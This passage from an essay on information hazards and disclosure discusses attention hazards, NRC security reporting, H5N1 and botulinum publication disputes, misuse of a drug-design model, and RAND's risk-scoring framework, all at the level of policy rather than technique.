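The best-known evidence that an attention hazard can be real comes from a memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, bought two computers in Kabul after the Taliban lost the city in November 2001, and described their contents in *The Atlantic* in September 2004. According to his article, as quoted by ArtsJournal (2004), al-Zawahiri had been the main user of one, which held nearly a thousand text documents. Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files* repeated the *Journal*'s statement that American officials had confirmed the files were authentic.

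The memo dates from April 15, 1999, more than two years before the computer changed hands. *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at the West Point military academy, reproduces it from Cullison's account. Al-Zawahiri told al-Qaeda's military chief that, although these weapons were extremely dangerous, al-Qaeda had noticed them only because "the enemy drew our attention to them". He meant the enemy's repeated warnings that such weapons were simple to make from materials that anyone could easily get. The programme began the following month.

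This is direct testimony from a man who helped to start a weapons programme, writing privately to a colleague and with no obvious reason to flatter his enemies. It supports Lewis and colleagues' conclusion about the programme's origin. But al-Zawahiri did not name the warnings he meant. The West Point article plausibly suggests, but does not prove, that he had in mind a 1997 television interview in which the American defense secretary held up a bag of sugar to show how little anthrax could kill half of Washington.

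George Tenet, who directed the CIA at the time, had a different explanation. He thought al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Both accounts could be true, since the attack gave Western officials a reason to issue warnings. Bin Laden had also called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998, so al-Zawahiri was writing for a group that already wanted them.

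The attention did not lead to a weapon, either. The programme started with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Its first scientist failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor abandoned the laboratory after the American-led invasion in October 2001. An American commission later concluded that the programme had got further than intelligence agencies had believed, so the failure is only partly reassuring.

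One memo cannot establish how often warnings have this effect. Groups that heard the same warnings and did nothing left no memos about it, and this memo doesn't record how many defences the warnings improved. Its most useful detail is that al-Zawahiri's attention was caught by the claim that the weapons were easy to make. A discloser can often leave that claim out. The pump researcher has to say that an outsider could change a patient's dose, because hospitals need to know how serious the flaw is, but she doesn't have to add that the attack would be cheap or quick.

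### When silence gives the secret away

Silence can also attract attention. In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside cause. In early 1942, he searched foreign physics journals for responses to the discovery. He found none, and he noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared and that the leading physicists in the field seemed to have stopped publishing. He concluded that the Americans had made the work secret because they were trying to build a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

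American physicists withheld their papers to keep useful results from Germany, but they made the same mistake as an agency that answers nine requests and refuses the tenth. They had published freely on fission since 1939, so a careful reader could infer from the sudden gap that a programme probably existed, though not how to build a bomb.

Flerov's letter was only one cause of the Soviet project, because spies had already passed British findings about the bomb to Moscow. The physicists' silence may still have been worthwhile if it withheld results that Germany could have used. The episode is better evidence about how to keep silent than about whether to do so. Silence reveals much more when a field has stopped publishing on a subject than when it has never published on it.

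Well-meaning people may also run into a hazard by accident if no one has told them it exists. Lewis and colleagues describe how the Australian government weighed this risk in 2001, after Australian researchers found that a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. The government judged publication safer, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it could do.

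### The warning about mirror life

The same reasoning applies to mirror life, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, and natural cells build their proteins and DNA from only one form of each building block. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that bacteria built from the opposite forms might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. The viruses and predators that limit natural bacteria might also be unable to attack them. The scientists urged laboratories not to make such bacteria, and funders not to fund the work, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

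Nobody had made a mirror bacterium, and the scientists thought doing so was probably at least a decade away. A public warning still made sense because the people most likely to make one were researchers with harmless motives, and some of the signatories had themselves worked towards mirror cells. A private warning could not have reached every laboratory that might take up the idea, or the funders who would pay for it. An early warning also came before anyone had spent a career or a large grant on the goal.

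No working recipe for mirror bacteria existed, so the scientists had none to withhold. They did publish a technical report of about 300 pages on the risks and feasibility of mirror bacteria, which disclosed much more than the existence of a concern. They went into this much detail because other biologists would have had little reason to give up a line of research over an unexplained warning.

Critics objected that the danger was distant and speculative, and that alarm could hamper useful work on mirror-image molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. The signatories had tried to avoid hampering such work by limiting their proposal to self-replicating organisms. The attention hazard is a harder objection, because Lewis and colleagues suggest that disclosure may need stronger reasons when the worst case threatens civilisation, and the signatories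 were describing a hazard of roughly that size.

Events in 2025 have so far fit the signatories' hopes. Scientists met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris that June to debate the risks and what limits to set on research. In October Atanda and colleagues listed mirror life among the emerging fields for which RAND needs broader disclosure rules than existing government policies provide. We can't tell from this whether the warning also interested someone with bad intentions, who would have good reason to keep quiet. The case for announcing the hazard still looks stronger, because well-meaning laboratories were already moving towards it and anyone seeking to misuse it would face the same decade of difficult work.

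### Choosing for the pump

These cases suggest some questions that the pump researcher can ask before she decides.

Hospitals that know about the hazard can protect themselves by switching off wireless updates. This is a strong reason to tell them, and it rules out a Glomar response (refusing to confirm or deny that the hazard exists), which would withhold the one instruction they need.

The bare news that the hazard exists would give an attacker a little new information, since it identifies the part of the pump to examine. How much is new also depends on who the attackers are. Lewis and colleagues argue that disclosers can share easily discovered facts widely when the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated ones, who probably know those facts already. When there are many unskilled attackers, publishing even an easily discovered fact can be risky, because most of them would never have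 found it. That risk is small for the pump, because the bare news is of little use to unskilled attackers.

She could warn the affected people privately for a short time, but with 300 hospitals involved, she should expect a leak. If the news leaks before she announces anything, patients will hear about the flaw from a stranger, without the advice that should come with it.

*Would her silence be noticeable?* If 300 hospitals switched off wireless updates in the same week, their suppliers and staff would wonder why. An attacker could infer that something was being hidden, as Flerov did from the missing papers.

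The answers favour a public announcement, with the hospitals told shortly beforehand if the manufacturer can arrange it. But if only one hospital used the pump, she could tell only that hospital. If the manufacturer could repair every pump overnight without the hospitals' help, she could wait until morning to announce the hazard.

She will still need to refuse some questions after the announcement. A reporter might go through the parts of the update system one by one and ask whether each is at fault. If she denies the wrong guesses and declines to comment on the right one, she will reveal the faulty check. She has to give the same refusal to every guess, including the absurd ones.

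## Saying whether the hazard is managed, and by whom

Once the pump researcher has announced the flaw, hospitals will ask whether anyone is dealing with it. The manufacturer could reply that it takes the matter seriously and is working on a solution. That would be true even if one engineer had only read the researcher's email, and it could still be true a year later with nothing repaired.

Hospitals can act on a statement about management if it answers four questions:

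1. Who is responsible for the repair? Hospitals need someone to call, and regulators need someone to hold to account.
2. Is temporary protection in place? The answer tells a hospital whether it can go on using the pump today.
3. What remains to be done, and by when? Without a date, nobody can say that the repair is late.
4. Who checked, and what did they check? An inspector who has tested a pump knows more than one who has read the manufacturer's report.

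A discloser can answer all of these without explaining how to cause the harm. In 2002 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, posted an entry online about security at the Vermont Yankee plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *UCS Comments on Possible Improvements to the Level of Openness and Transparency* (2008), a submission from an advocacy group, presents the entry as a model. The NRC graded the problem Yellow, the second most serious of its four colours, and described it only as weaknesses in the plant's "response strategy". It added that an NRC security specialist had confirmed that the plant was keeping up its temporary measures. People living nearby could learn that the problem was serious, that the plant had covered it for the time being, and that a government inspector had checked those measures. An attacker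 would have learned only the general area of the weakness.

Two years later the NRC stopped publishing such entries.

### How the NRC closed its security findings and partly reopened them

Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC published almost everything about its security inspections except specially protected details, such as alarm layouts and guards' response plans. Anyone could look up a plant's security record and compare it with those of similar plants, according to the NRC's *Possible Improvements to the Level of Openness and Transparency of Information*, a background paper for a 2008 public consultation. In 2002 the agency's commissioners told staff to withhold information that would give a terrorist a clear and significant benefit. In 2004 they widened this to anything that "could reasonably be expected to be useful" in planning or carrying out an attack, which let staff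 withhold facts that would help an attacker only slightly.

The staff also gave the commissioners options for the inspection results, from returning to the old practice to withholding everything. In March 2004 the commissioners kept security in the agency's rating programme for nuclear plants but ordered staff to "make no information publicly available", according to the NRC's inspection manual. Staff removed the results from the website that August.

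The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that NRC staff had reviewed the same kind of information after the 2001 attacks and judged it safe to put back online. The NRC says it wants to keep security information from adversaries, but the group complains that the commissioners never explained what had changed since the staff's review. It suspects the commissioners feared bad publicity, because the agency was about to resume its mock attacks on plants, and many plants had done badly in them before 2001. The group is only guessing, but a public explanation would have made its guess easier to dismiss.

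In April 2006 the NRC's commissioners agreed to publish the cover letters of security inspection reports. A cover letter gives the dates of the inspection and whether inspectors found a problem, according to the NRC's consultation notice (2008). It also says whether the problem involved a broader weakness, such as human error or staff reluctance to raise concerns. Readers therefore learn who did the inspection and when, but almost nothing about what the inspectors found.

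The NRC also sends Congress an annual report in two parts, as Congress has required since 2005. The NRC (2026) sent the latest one on June 16 with an open enclosure, which gives totals, and a closed enclosure, which describes each finding. The agency asked the recipients to show the closed enclosure only to people who need to know. The letter sent with them was marked "Official Use Only", but only while it was attached to the closed enclosure. In the letter, the NRC promises that when inspectors find a problem, it makes sure the plant provides equivalent protection, such as extra armed guards, until the plant has fixed the problem.

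The public can also consult an online table of plants, which distinguishes only between Green, the lowest grade, and anything worse. A resident can therefore learn that a nearby plant has a security problem worse than Green, but not whether the NRC considers it moderate or severe.

### The argument over yearly figures

In 2008 the open report combined three years of results, counting ten findings from 66 inspections that included mock attacks. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that this concealed the trend. The yearly count could have fallen from six to three to one, which would mean security was improving, or risen from one to three to six, which would mean it was getting worse. The group argued that yearly totals would not help an enemy, because plants had already corrected the weaknesses behind them and an industry-wide figure does not reveal which plant has which problem.

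The group went further and asked the NRC to resume full publication of individual findings. A plant must correct a weakness immediately or compensate for it with temporary measures, so no weakness that inspectors have found should be unprotected. The group argued that by still withholding a finding, the NRC implies that these measures are of little value and that secrecy is the plant's only real protection. This is a good argument about a single plant, but it is weaker when the same weakness might exist undetected at other plants.

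The agency's staff addressed that possibility in their reply. In *Options for Security Openness, Transparency, and Reactor Oversight Process Improvements*, Borchardt (2008), the agency's executive director for operations, proposed to the commissioners three tests for releasing information about a plant's security. The release had to be legal, help an ordinary reader understand the inspections, and be safe. Information was safe to release if it revealed no weakness at one site or across many, was of no use in planning an attack, and concerned a problem that the plant had already corrected or compensated for.

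The staff thought that the agency could meet these tests and still name the sites with findings in the annual report, along with the general area and colour of each finding. They preferred this to full restoration, partly because of the work needed to separate open material from secret material. Full restoration, they said, would take the equivalent of 3.1 full-time employees to set up and another 3.2 to edit each year's reports, for a marginal gain in openness.

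Borchardt did not directly answer the request for yearly totals, but the NRC now publishes them. The open report for 2023 charts inspections and findings for every year since 2015. In 2011 the commissioners approved bringing security results back into the main rating programme. However, the open reports for 2023 and 2025 do not list the sites with findings.

### What the figures can and cannot tell a reader

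The table's figures for 2015 come from Tabirian's *NRC's 2015 Security Inspections Yield Mostly Low-Significance Findings*, those for 2023 from the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program*, and those for 2025 from the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. All three sources cover power plants and the few factories that handle highly enriched uranium. The number of findings for 2024 is calculated from the NRC's statement that findings fell by 48% in 2025.

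| Year | Inspections | Findings | Findings per 100 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 242 | 138 | 57 |
| 2023 | 184 | 168 | 91 |
| 2024 | 180 | About 123 | About 68 |
| 2025 | 162 | 64 | 40 |

The rate was much higher in 2023 than in 2015, partly because the NRC added cybersecurity to its routine inspections in 2022. The cybersecurity inspections produced 94 of the 168 findings in 2023, so the higher rate doesn't show that security had deteriorated.

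The fall in findings in 2025 is hard to interpret for a similar reason. A lapse in government funding stopped routine inspections from October 1 to November 12, but the missing inspections account for only about 12 of the 59 fewer findings. At the 2024 rate, the 162 inspections in 2025 would still have produced about 111 findings.

The remaining drop could mean that plants were more secure, that each inspection covered less, or both. In June 2025 the NRC told inspectors to check only the minimum number of items each procedure requires, unless a plant's performance gave them a reason to check more. At power plants, inspectors completed 54 inspections of access control (who and what may enter) in 2023 and 53 in 2025, but their findings fell from 16 to 3. If the NRC published the total number of items inspectors checked, readers could begin to separate these explanations, and the figure would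 not identify any plant.

Inspectors put 62 of the 64 findings in 2025 in the lowest grades, so readers can conclude that the inspectors considered nearly all of the problems minor. The other two findings led to stronger enforcement action, but the public report does not name the plants or describe the violations.

Outsiders also can't easily judge the grades. In a mock attack, a team tries to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to damage the reactor. In 2025 the NRC rated 30 of 33 exercises effective, one marginal and two ineffective. An ineffective rating means that the plant did not show it could carry out its defence plan effectively. For every ineffective exercise since 2018, the agency graded the findings Green, meaning "very low" significance. There may be good reasons for that, but they would be in the closed part of the report.

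Later figures will be even harder to compare with earlier ones. NRC staff estimated that their latest proposals, together with some earlier ones, would cut the hours of direct security inspection by about half. In 2026 the commissioners told staff to make many of the changes. Staff have also proposed, in a separate paper, a new method of grading findings, which could slightly change what a Green finding means. After 2028 the agency plans to stop running the mock attacks itself and instead observe a single exercise run by the plant's operator, so it would then be misleading to say that the NRC "tested" the guards.

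### Certificates and reading rooms

American water utilities disclose much less. Under America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018, every utility that serves more than 3,300 people must assess its risks from attacks and natural disasters every five years. The utility keeps the assessment and sends the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) only a certificate that identifies the utility, gives the date and states that the assessment is done. The second round of deadlines ended on June 30, 2026, the deadline for the smallest utilities that the law covers.

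This design is sensible because a federal office with thousands of assessments would hold a catalogue of weak points in the country's water supply, and a single leak could expose them all. But the certificate shows only who is responsible. A utility that found ten serious weaknesses and repaired none could truthfully send the same certificate as one that repaired all of them.

Chemical plants have to disclose more. EPA's *Release scenarios for substances exhibiting flammability and toxicity* explains that a plant holding large amounts of certain dangerous substances must work out what would happen in a worst-case release and in more likely ones, and record its accidents over the past five years. The scenarios help neighbours judge the danger they face, but could also help someone choose a target.

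The government therefore lets people read the scenarios and take notes, but not make photocopies. EPA's *Federal Reading Rooms for Risk Management Plans (RMP)*, updated in November 2025, sets out the rules. A visitor who shows photo identification and signs in may read the scenarios for up to ten plants a month, anywhere in the country. Visitors who bring proof of address can also read the scenarios for every plant that could affect the area where they live or work.

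Under these rules, a person can easily learn about one plant but would need five years to read the scenarios for 600, although a group could divide the work. The rules also discourage the people they are meant to serve. The consultancy Primatech reports that EPA itself once argued that reading rooms were not a realistic way for the public to get information about these plants.

People can find some of the less sensitive material more easily. As of January 2025, an EPA online tool gave each plant's accident history, emergency information and the names of its regulated chemicals. In February 2026 the agency proposed to rescind most of the public-information requirements it had adopted in 2024 and to provide limited information through the tool instead. EPA's *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule* still described this as a proposal in August 2026. A separate 1999 law sets the limits on copying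 the scenarios.

| Design | What outsiders learn | Who can see the rest | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant security | Industry totals, and whether a named plant has a problem above the lowest grade | The operator, the NRC and members of Congress who need to know | NRC inspectors |
| Water utilities | That a named utility has assessed its risks, and when | The utility | The utility itself |
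| Chemical plants | Chemicals, past accidents and emergency information | Anyone with photo identification can read the accident scenarios, for ten plants a month | The plant works out its own scenarios, and visitors can question them |

The nuclear design gives outsiders the best reason to trust the result, because the inspectors do not work for the plant. The chemical design gives neighbours more detail about their own danger. Someone disclosing a hazard like the pump would want both the independent check and the local detail, since a hospital needs to know whether its own pumps are safe.

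### How these statements fail

Outsiders cannot test some reassurances. In 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at a nuclear fuel plant in Erwin, Tennessee, and could have started an uncontrolled chain reaction. The Federation of American Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Increase Openness on Security Info* (2008) quotes a congressman's complaint that the NRC did not tell the public or Congress for 13 months. Since 2004, the agency had been withholding all inspection information about certain fuel plants, including safety information. During those 13 months, neighbours could not have discovered that a general assurance about the plant left out a serious accident. In 2007, the commissioners ordered staff to edit and release many of the safety documents.

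A reassurance is untestable if its author could give it whether or not the protection worked. One remedy is to let a few outsiders see everything. The Union of Concerned Scientists proposed a temporary panel with security clearances, including a reporter, a congressional staff member and representatives of a public-interest group, a state government and the industry. The panel would compare the open report with the closed one and publish a letter on whether the open version was fair. Its members could still be too trusting, but they would have less reason than the NRC to protect the agency's reputation. Cryptographic proof can provide similar assurance for some technical claims.

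Other statements reveal a target. Borchardt wanted to name nuclear plants with findings but to keep withholding the names of organisations that hold worrying quantities of radioactive material. The distinction makes sense because everyone knows where the nuclear plants are, but a thief may not know which hospital or factory keeps a dangerous source. A name is a warning sign when it reveals where the weakness is but doesn't help readers protect themselves. This also applies to the names of people. If the pump manufacturer names the engineer who is writing the repair, an attacker learns whom to trick or threaten for the details, while the phone number of a staffed office would help a hospital just as much.

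Naming nobody also has a drawback. The Union of Concerned Scientists argued that public safety ratings give companies a reason to improve because investors pay attention to them, and that hiding the security ratings shielded poor performers. A statement should therefore usually name the responsible organisation but not individuals or exposed sites.

Describing a fault as "being fixed" can also become a way to postpone the repair. Temporary protection makes the fault less urgent, and a company may find it cheaper to keep paying extra guards than to replace a faulty alarm system. In its letter to Congress, the NRC promises protection until a plant corrects the fault but sets no general deadline. The open report gives the number of new findings that year but not the number of older ones still uncorrected, so readers could not detect a growing backlog.

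Readers can spot delay when successive statements repeat the same wording, or when the promised date moves each time without an explanation. A regulator could expose it by publishing how many faults remain uncorrected and how long the oldest has been open. Both numbers would be safe to publish under the Union of Concerned Scientists' reasoning about yearly totals, because neither identifies a plant.

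### The pump's management statement

The pump manufacturer could publish the following notice. All of its details are invented.

> **Wireless updates on our infusion pump: progress on June 1**
>
> Our device security office is responsible for the repair, and hospitals can reach it at any hour through our service line. Until the repair is ready, hospitals should keep wireless updates switched off. So far, 261 of the 300 hospitals have confirmed that they have done this, and we are calling the other 39. We are testing the repair and expect to release it by July 15. Hospitals will then need to install it on about 40,000 pumps, and on the first of each month we will publish the number that still need it. An independent laboratory has the full technical details. It has tested the pump and confirmed that switching off wireless updates blocks this flaw, but it has not yet tested the repair. We have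 sent its report to the Food and Drug Administration. We know of no attack that used this flaw, but the pump's records might not show one.

The notice reveals that 39 hospitals may still be exposed, but not which ones. Publishing the number carries some risk, but it is reasonable because it shows that the temporary protection is incomplete and puts some pressure on the hospitals that have not replied. The risk grows as the number shrinks. If only one hospital remained and its staff had complained publicly about the extra work, an attacker could guess which one it was. The manufacturer could then write "fewer than ten" instead of the exact number.

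If the repair is late, the next notice should give both the old and new dates and explain the delay. The manufacturer should also keep reporting how many hospitals have wireless updates switched off. This temporary protection means staff have to install all other updates by hand, so some will be tempted to turn the wireless system back on.

The manufacturer's lawyers may want to delete the sentence admitting that the laboratory has not yet tested the software fix. Without that sentence, a hospital could assume that the laboratory's approval also covers the fix, and switch wireless updates back on as soon as the fix arrives.

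## Choosing which details to leave out of a research paper

Scientists write research papers so that other scientists can check and repeat the work. This makes it harder to separate the warning from the instructions in a paper than in a public notice, because the methods that let a reader check a dangerous finding may also let a reader reproduce the danger. If the author leaves those methods out, readers have to take the result on trust.

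In December 2011 American officials asked two journals to publish influenza papers without their methods. Four months later the officials dropped the request, partly because they had found no way to share the methods with the people who needed them.

### Two papers on bird flu

By May 2012, the H5N1 strain of influenza, or bird flu, had killed 357 of the 604 people confirmed to have caught it, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a report for the US Congress (Gottron and Shea, 2012). Nearly all of those infected had caught the virus from poultry, since it does not pass easily from person to person. Scientists did not know whether it could evolve to do so.

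Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin, both funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, independently made altered flu viruses that spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets to study how flu might spread between people, so the results were evidence that the altered viruses could spread that way too. Fouchier described his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent his paper to *Science*. Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

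The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. Its members unanimously advised against publishing either in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) says the board wanted the papers to report the general conclusions but omit the methods and any other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board also wanted them to say more about the benefits of the research and the precautions that protected laboratory workers and the public. In the terms used for the infusion pump, the board recommended publishing the existence layer, expanding the management layer and withholding the operational layer.

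The NSABB wanted to keep the conclusions as a warning that H5N1 might adapt to mammals. Governments prepare for a pandemic partly according to how likely it seems, and they could act on the warning without knowing the methods behind it. The board wanted to remove the methods because, as its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) later explained, they would enable others to make a strain that spread through the air between mammals.

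But scientists who monitor flu in birds and people needed more than the warning. They wanted to know which genetic changes to look for, and those were among the details the board wanted to withhold.

The board's advice was not binding. Both teams reluctantly accepted it, according to WRVO's public radio report *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012). The board (NSABB) recorded in its *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) that the journals' editors would consider publishing the shortened papers only if the relevant flu researchers could obtain the full details some other way.

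### The channel nobody built

Officials promised to set up a secure system for sharing the details. About five years earlier, John Steinbruner of the University of Maryland and his collaborators had studied a similar scenario and told the board that the government would need a way to share such information with vetted users. Steinbruner said the warning had no effect. Paul Keim, the board's acting chairman, said in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* that working out how to distribute the information was "not our job".

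Ken Berns, another member of the board, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for forwarding the details and that no agency was willing to do it.

Export controls made the task harder. They restrict the transfer of equipment and information that could help someone make weapons. Basic research is normally exempt, but only if the researchers share their results openly. When the two teams agreed to limit who could read their papers, they lost the exemption and could no longer discuss the work freely with colleagues abroad. Even the foreign experts who advised the board in March 2012 needed special American and Dutch licences to read the revised papers, and they had to return their paper copies.

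Withholding the details could also have weakened the monitoring that the papers were supposed to improve. Under an international agreement, countries share samples of flu viruses and receive some of the benefits of research on them. Gottron and Shea note that some of these countries might see restrictions on the results as a breach and become less willing to send samples.

In January 2012, the two teams and other flu scientists gave the officials some time by announcing a 60-day pause in this kind of experiment. NIH (2012) welcomed the pause and agreed to follow it, and it eventually lasted a year. In February 2012, however, the World Health Organization convened 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries, who called for full publication.

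### The board reverses its advice

The board met again on March 29 and 30, 2012. It had revised versions of both papers, unpublished data on the virus in nature and a classified security briefing. One author had also clarified that his altered virus spread through the air between ferrets but killed them only when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe.

NSABB members voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections. The majority added the condition that Fouchier not include anything further that would help someone build a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals. The table shows how the NSABB described the disagreement over his paper.

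| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone misuse the paper soon? | No. The altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. | Yes. The viruses could spread through the air and appeared to be as dangerous as the natural strain. |
| Would the details help people watch for a pandemic? | They may help officials judge the risk from strains found in animals and prepare vaccines. | Not soon. Wild viruses may evolve differently, and existing monitoring could not detect a highly contagious strain before it spread. |
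| Would withholding the details damage cooperation? | Yes. Other countries could conclude that the United States was hiding useful health information. | Cooperation is essential, but the benefits of sharing these details would probably not arrive soon. |

A test such as "could someone misuse this?" is hard to apply, as the first row shows. Eighteen experts read the paper and questioned its author but still disagreed about how dangerous his virus was. The board later acknowledged that such assessments depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

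Accounts differ on how much the missing channel affected the vote. Board member Michael Imperiale told WRVO that officials had said a system for sharing with only some people "wouldn't be possible", which left a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. According to the board's report, officials had not yet found a mechanism but were still looking. Berns said that "they couldn't make redaction work". Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, accepted the new advice in April and attributed it to the value of the findings and the low risk of direct misuse, without mentioning the channel.

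These accounts are compatible. The new evidence probably persuaded some members that the papers were safer than they had thought, but a member who still preferred the December plan no longer had a practical way to vote for it. The majority still expected other findings to emerge soon that should reach only certain researchers and health officials, and it urged the government to build a system for sharing them.

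*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on May 2. Fouchier had to wait for the Dutch government, which was still applying its export controls, and *Science* published his paper on June 22. *Nature*'s editors had commissioned their own assessment of Kawaoka's paper, which favoured full publication. They also announced that in future they would not consider removing key details from a paper or limiting access to selected readers, although the board was still asking the government to make that option possible.

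In November the board named four features that might justify restricting a paper on H5N1: the research produces a virus that could do substantial harm, the harm could come soon, vaccines and treatments are inadequate, and someone could misuse the results with little extra information and readily available skills. A paper might justify restriction without all four. The list is more useful than a general warning about "dual-use research" (legitimate research that someone could also use to do serious harm) because an author can argue about each feature separately. It would not have settled the dispute over Fouchier's paper, though, since the board's members had disagreed about the first and last features.

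### The toxin other laboratories could not check

The 2013 reports of botulinum "type H" followed the plan that the board had abandoned, withholding the toxin's sequence with their journal's permission. The reason was a claim that no antitoxin worked, which came from one group's tests. The antitoxins for the seven known types had failed to protect mice, and *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* reported that even a large excess of a research antitoxin had failed. Other laboratories could not easily check this claim. Without the sequence they couldn't compare the toxin with known ones, and without a sample of the organism they couldn't test antitoxins against it.

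The secrecy lasted about 14 months. In December 2014 a group that included scientists from the Food and Drug Administration published a draft genome of the organism, which showed that the toxin was a mosaic of two known types, A and F. Laboratories that had obtained the organism then found that existing antitoxin against type A neutralised the toxin, although the original authors had said existing antitoxins could not stop it. Scientists renamed the toxin FA. The original authors were right that it was unusual and harder to treat, as *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins* reports that existing antitoxins neutralise it much less efficiently than they do the standard toxins.

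Keim, who had chaired the biosecurity board during the H5N1 dispute, saw another danger in this kind of secrecy. In a commentary that Lewis and colleagues quote, he wrote that it is "unethical to impede research competitors for personal, professional, or commercial motives". The quotation is not evidence that the authors had such motives. But a scientist who withholds a sequence to protect the public also keeps a lead over rivals, and outsiders cannot tell which reason matters more. An author who withholds details should therefore let someone else decide which scientists may see them.

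The H5N1 papers would have been easier to trust in shortened form than the type H claim, because two teams using different methods had reached the same general conclusion. The type H claim had no such support when the journal agreed to omit the sequence. Before agreeing to a similar request, a journal could ask a second laboratory to repeat the crucial test in private. This would delay publication by some months, but in the type H case it would probably have been quicker than correcting the record afterwards.

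### A drug-design model and 40,000 toxic molecules

Leaving out data helps less when the idea is the dangerous part. In 2022, Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues described an example in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Their company used an AI model to propose molecules that might become drugs, normally avoiding toxic ones. For a Swiss government conference on how new technology might affect chemical and biological weapons, they had the model propose toxic molecules instead.

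In less than six hours, the model generated about 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. These included known nerve agents and many unfamiliar compounds that the model predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers did not make any of them. The predictions may be wrong, and anyone who wanted to use such a compound would still have to make it.

The paper reported this result without listing the molecules, which was sensible because a list would have given readers ready-made suggestions. But a chemist who already had a similar model could still learn from the paper that a model built to avoid toxicity can also be used to pursue it. The authors recognised this limit, writing that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them.

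They still had a good reason to publish. By their own account, they had spent decades using computers to improve health without thinking seriously about misuse, and other companies had probably not thought about it either. Developers of such models needed the warning before releasing them, and withholding it would have left the field unprepared for an idea that a malicious chemist might have had anyway. The case is still less comfortable than H5N1, because the public warning contained nearly the same information as the useful hint.

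### Scoring the risk before the paper exists

The H5N1 review began after the manuscripts were finished and Fouchier had spoken about his at a conference. Lewis and colleagues argue that a public dispute at this stage itself creates an attention hazard, so they prefer to identify the danger before the work begins.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, can do this with a framework that Atanda and colleagues published in October 2025. The project leader fills in two forms. The first form has ten questions, accompanies the proposal and usually takes less than half an hour. In it, the leader assesses whether the project is likely to discover, create or worsen an information hazard, who could exploit it, how serious the harm might be, and what benefits people would lose if RAND dropped the research or restricted the results. The second form has 16 questions, takes about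 an hour, and is due within eight weeks of the project's start and no later than its midpoint.

The two forms together make up the initial assessment. The team completes both again at the end of the project, before publication, in case the work has produced an unexpected hazard.

On the second form, the team scores likelihood from 1 ("almost no chance") to 5 ("almost certainly"), on a scale adapted from the one American intelligence agencies use, and consequence from 1 ("negligible impact") to 5 ("catastrophic impact"). The team averages its answers to four questions for each score, converts the averages into what the framework calls "anchored" scores, and looks up the pair on a five-by-five grid to find which of four risk groups the project falls into. The groups correspond to options ranging from unrestricted publication to abandoning the research.

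Atanda and colleagues give the example of a study that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequence. Likelihood answers of 2, 3, 3 and 4 would average 3, for instance, and consequence answers of 1, 2, 2 and 3 would average 2. These scores place the study in the grid's intermediate group, so the researchers may continue but should publish their results without the methodology or sensitive datasets.

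This is almost exactly what the biosecurity board recommended for H5N1 in 2011, and it has the same gap, because the framework's table of actions does not provide for giving the withheld methods to anyone at this level. The table lists sharing with selected readers only at the next level, where the researchers publish no results. Atanda and colleagues call the table a starting guide, so RAND's leaders could add restricted access for an intermediate study. They should probably do so routinely, since other scientists will want to check moderately dangerous results too.

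Atanda and colleagues also warn about the framework's grid. The lowest likelihood score covers everything from nearly impossible events to merely very unlikely ones, so chances of 0.01% and 1% can get the same score. If misuse of a finding would kill 10,000 people, a 0.01% chance of misuse means one expected death, while a 1% chance means 100. Both projects would get the same scores and the same advice. For rare but severe events, Atanda and colleagues therefore recommend careful judgement and perhaps a direct calculation of expected harm, as in the publication rule for the pump.

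Averaging causes a similar problem. Consequence scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1 also average 2, although the 5 stands for a catastrophic outcome. RAND's leaders read the written answers as well as the scores, and the written answers matter more in a case like this.

In the framework RAND designed for its own research, the project leader fills in the forms and also has the most to gain from publishing. Lewis and colleagues observe that universities seldom give tenure for papers a scientist has chosen not to publish. If the project leader answers "no" to the first question and the organisation's leaders agree, the assessment ends. The leaders can consult a group of independent experts on a difficult case, but they make the final decision. Atanda and colleagues caution that the framework would probably not be sufficient for laboratory experiments, which may produce dangerous organisms as well as dangerous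 information.

### A paper with a channel attached

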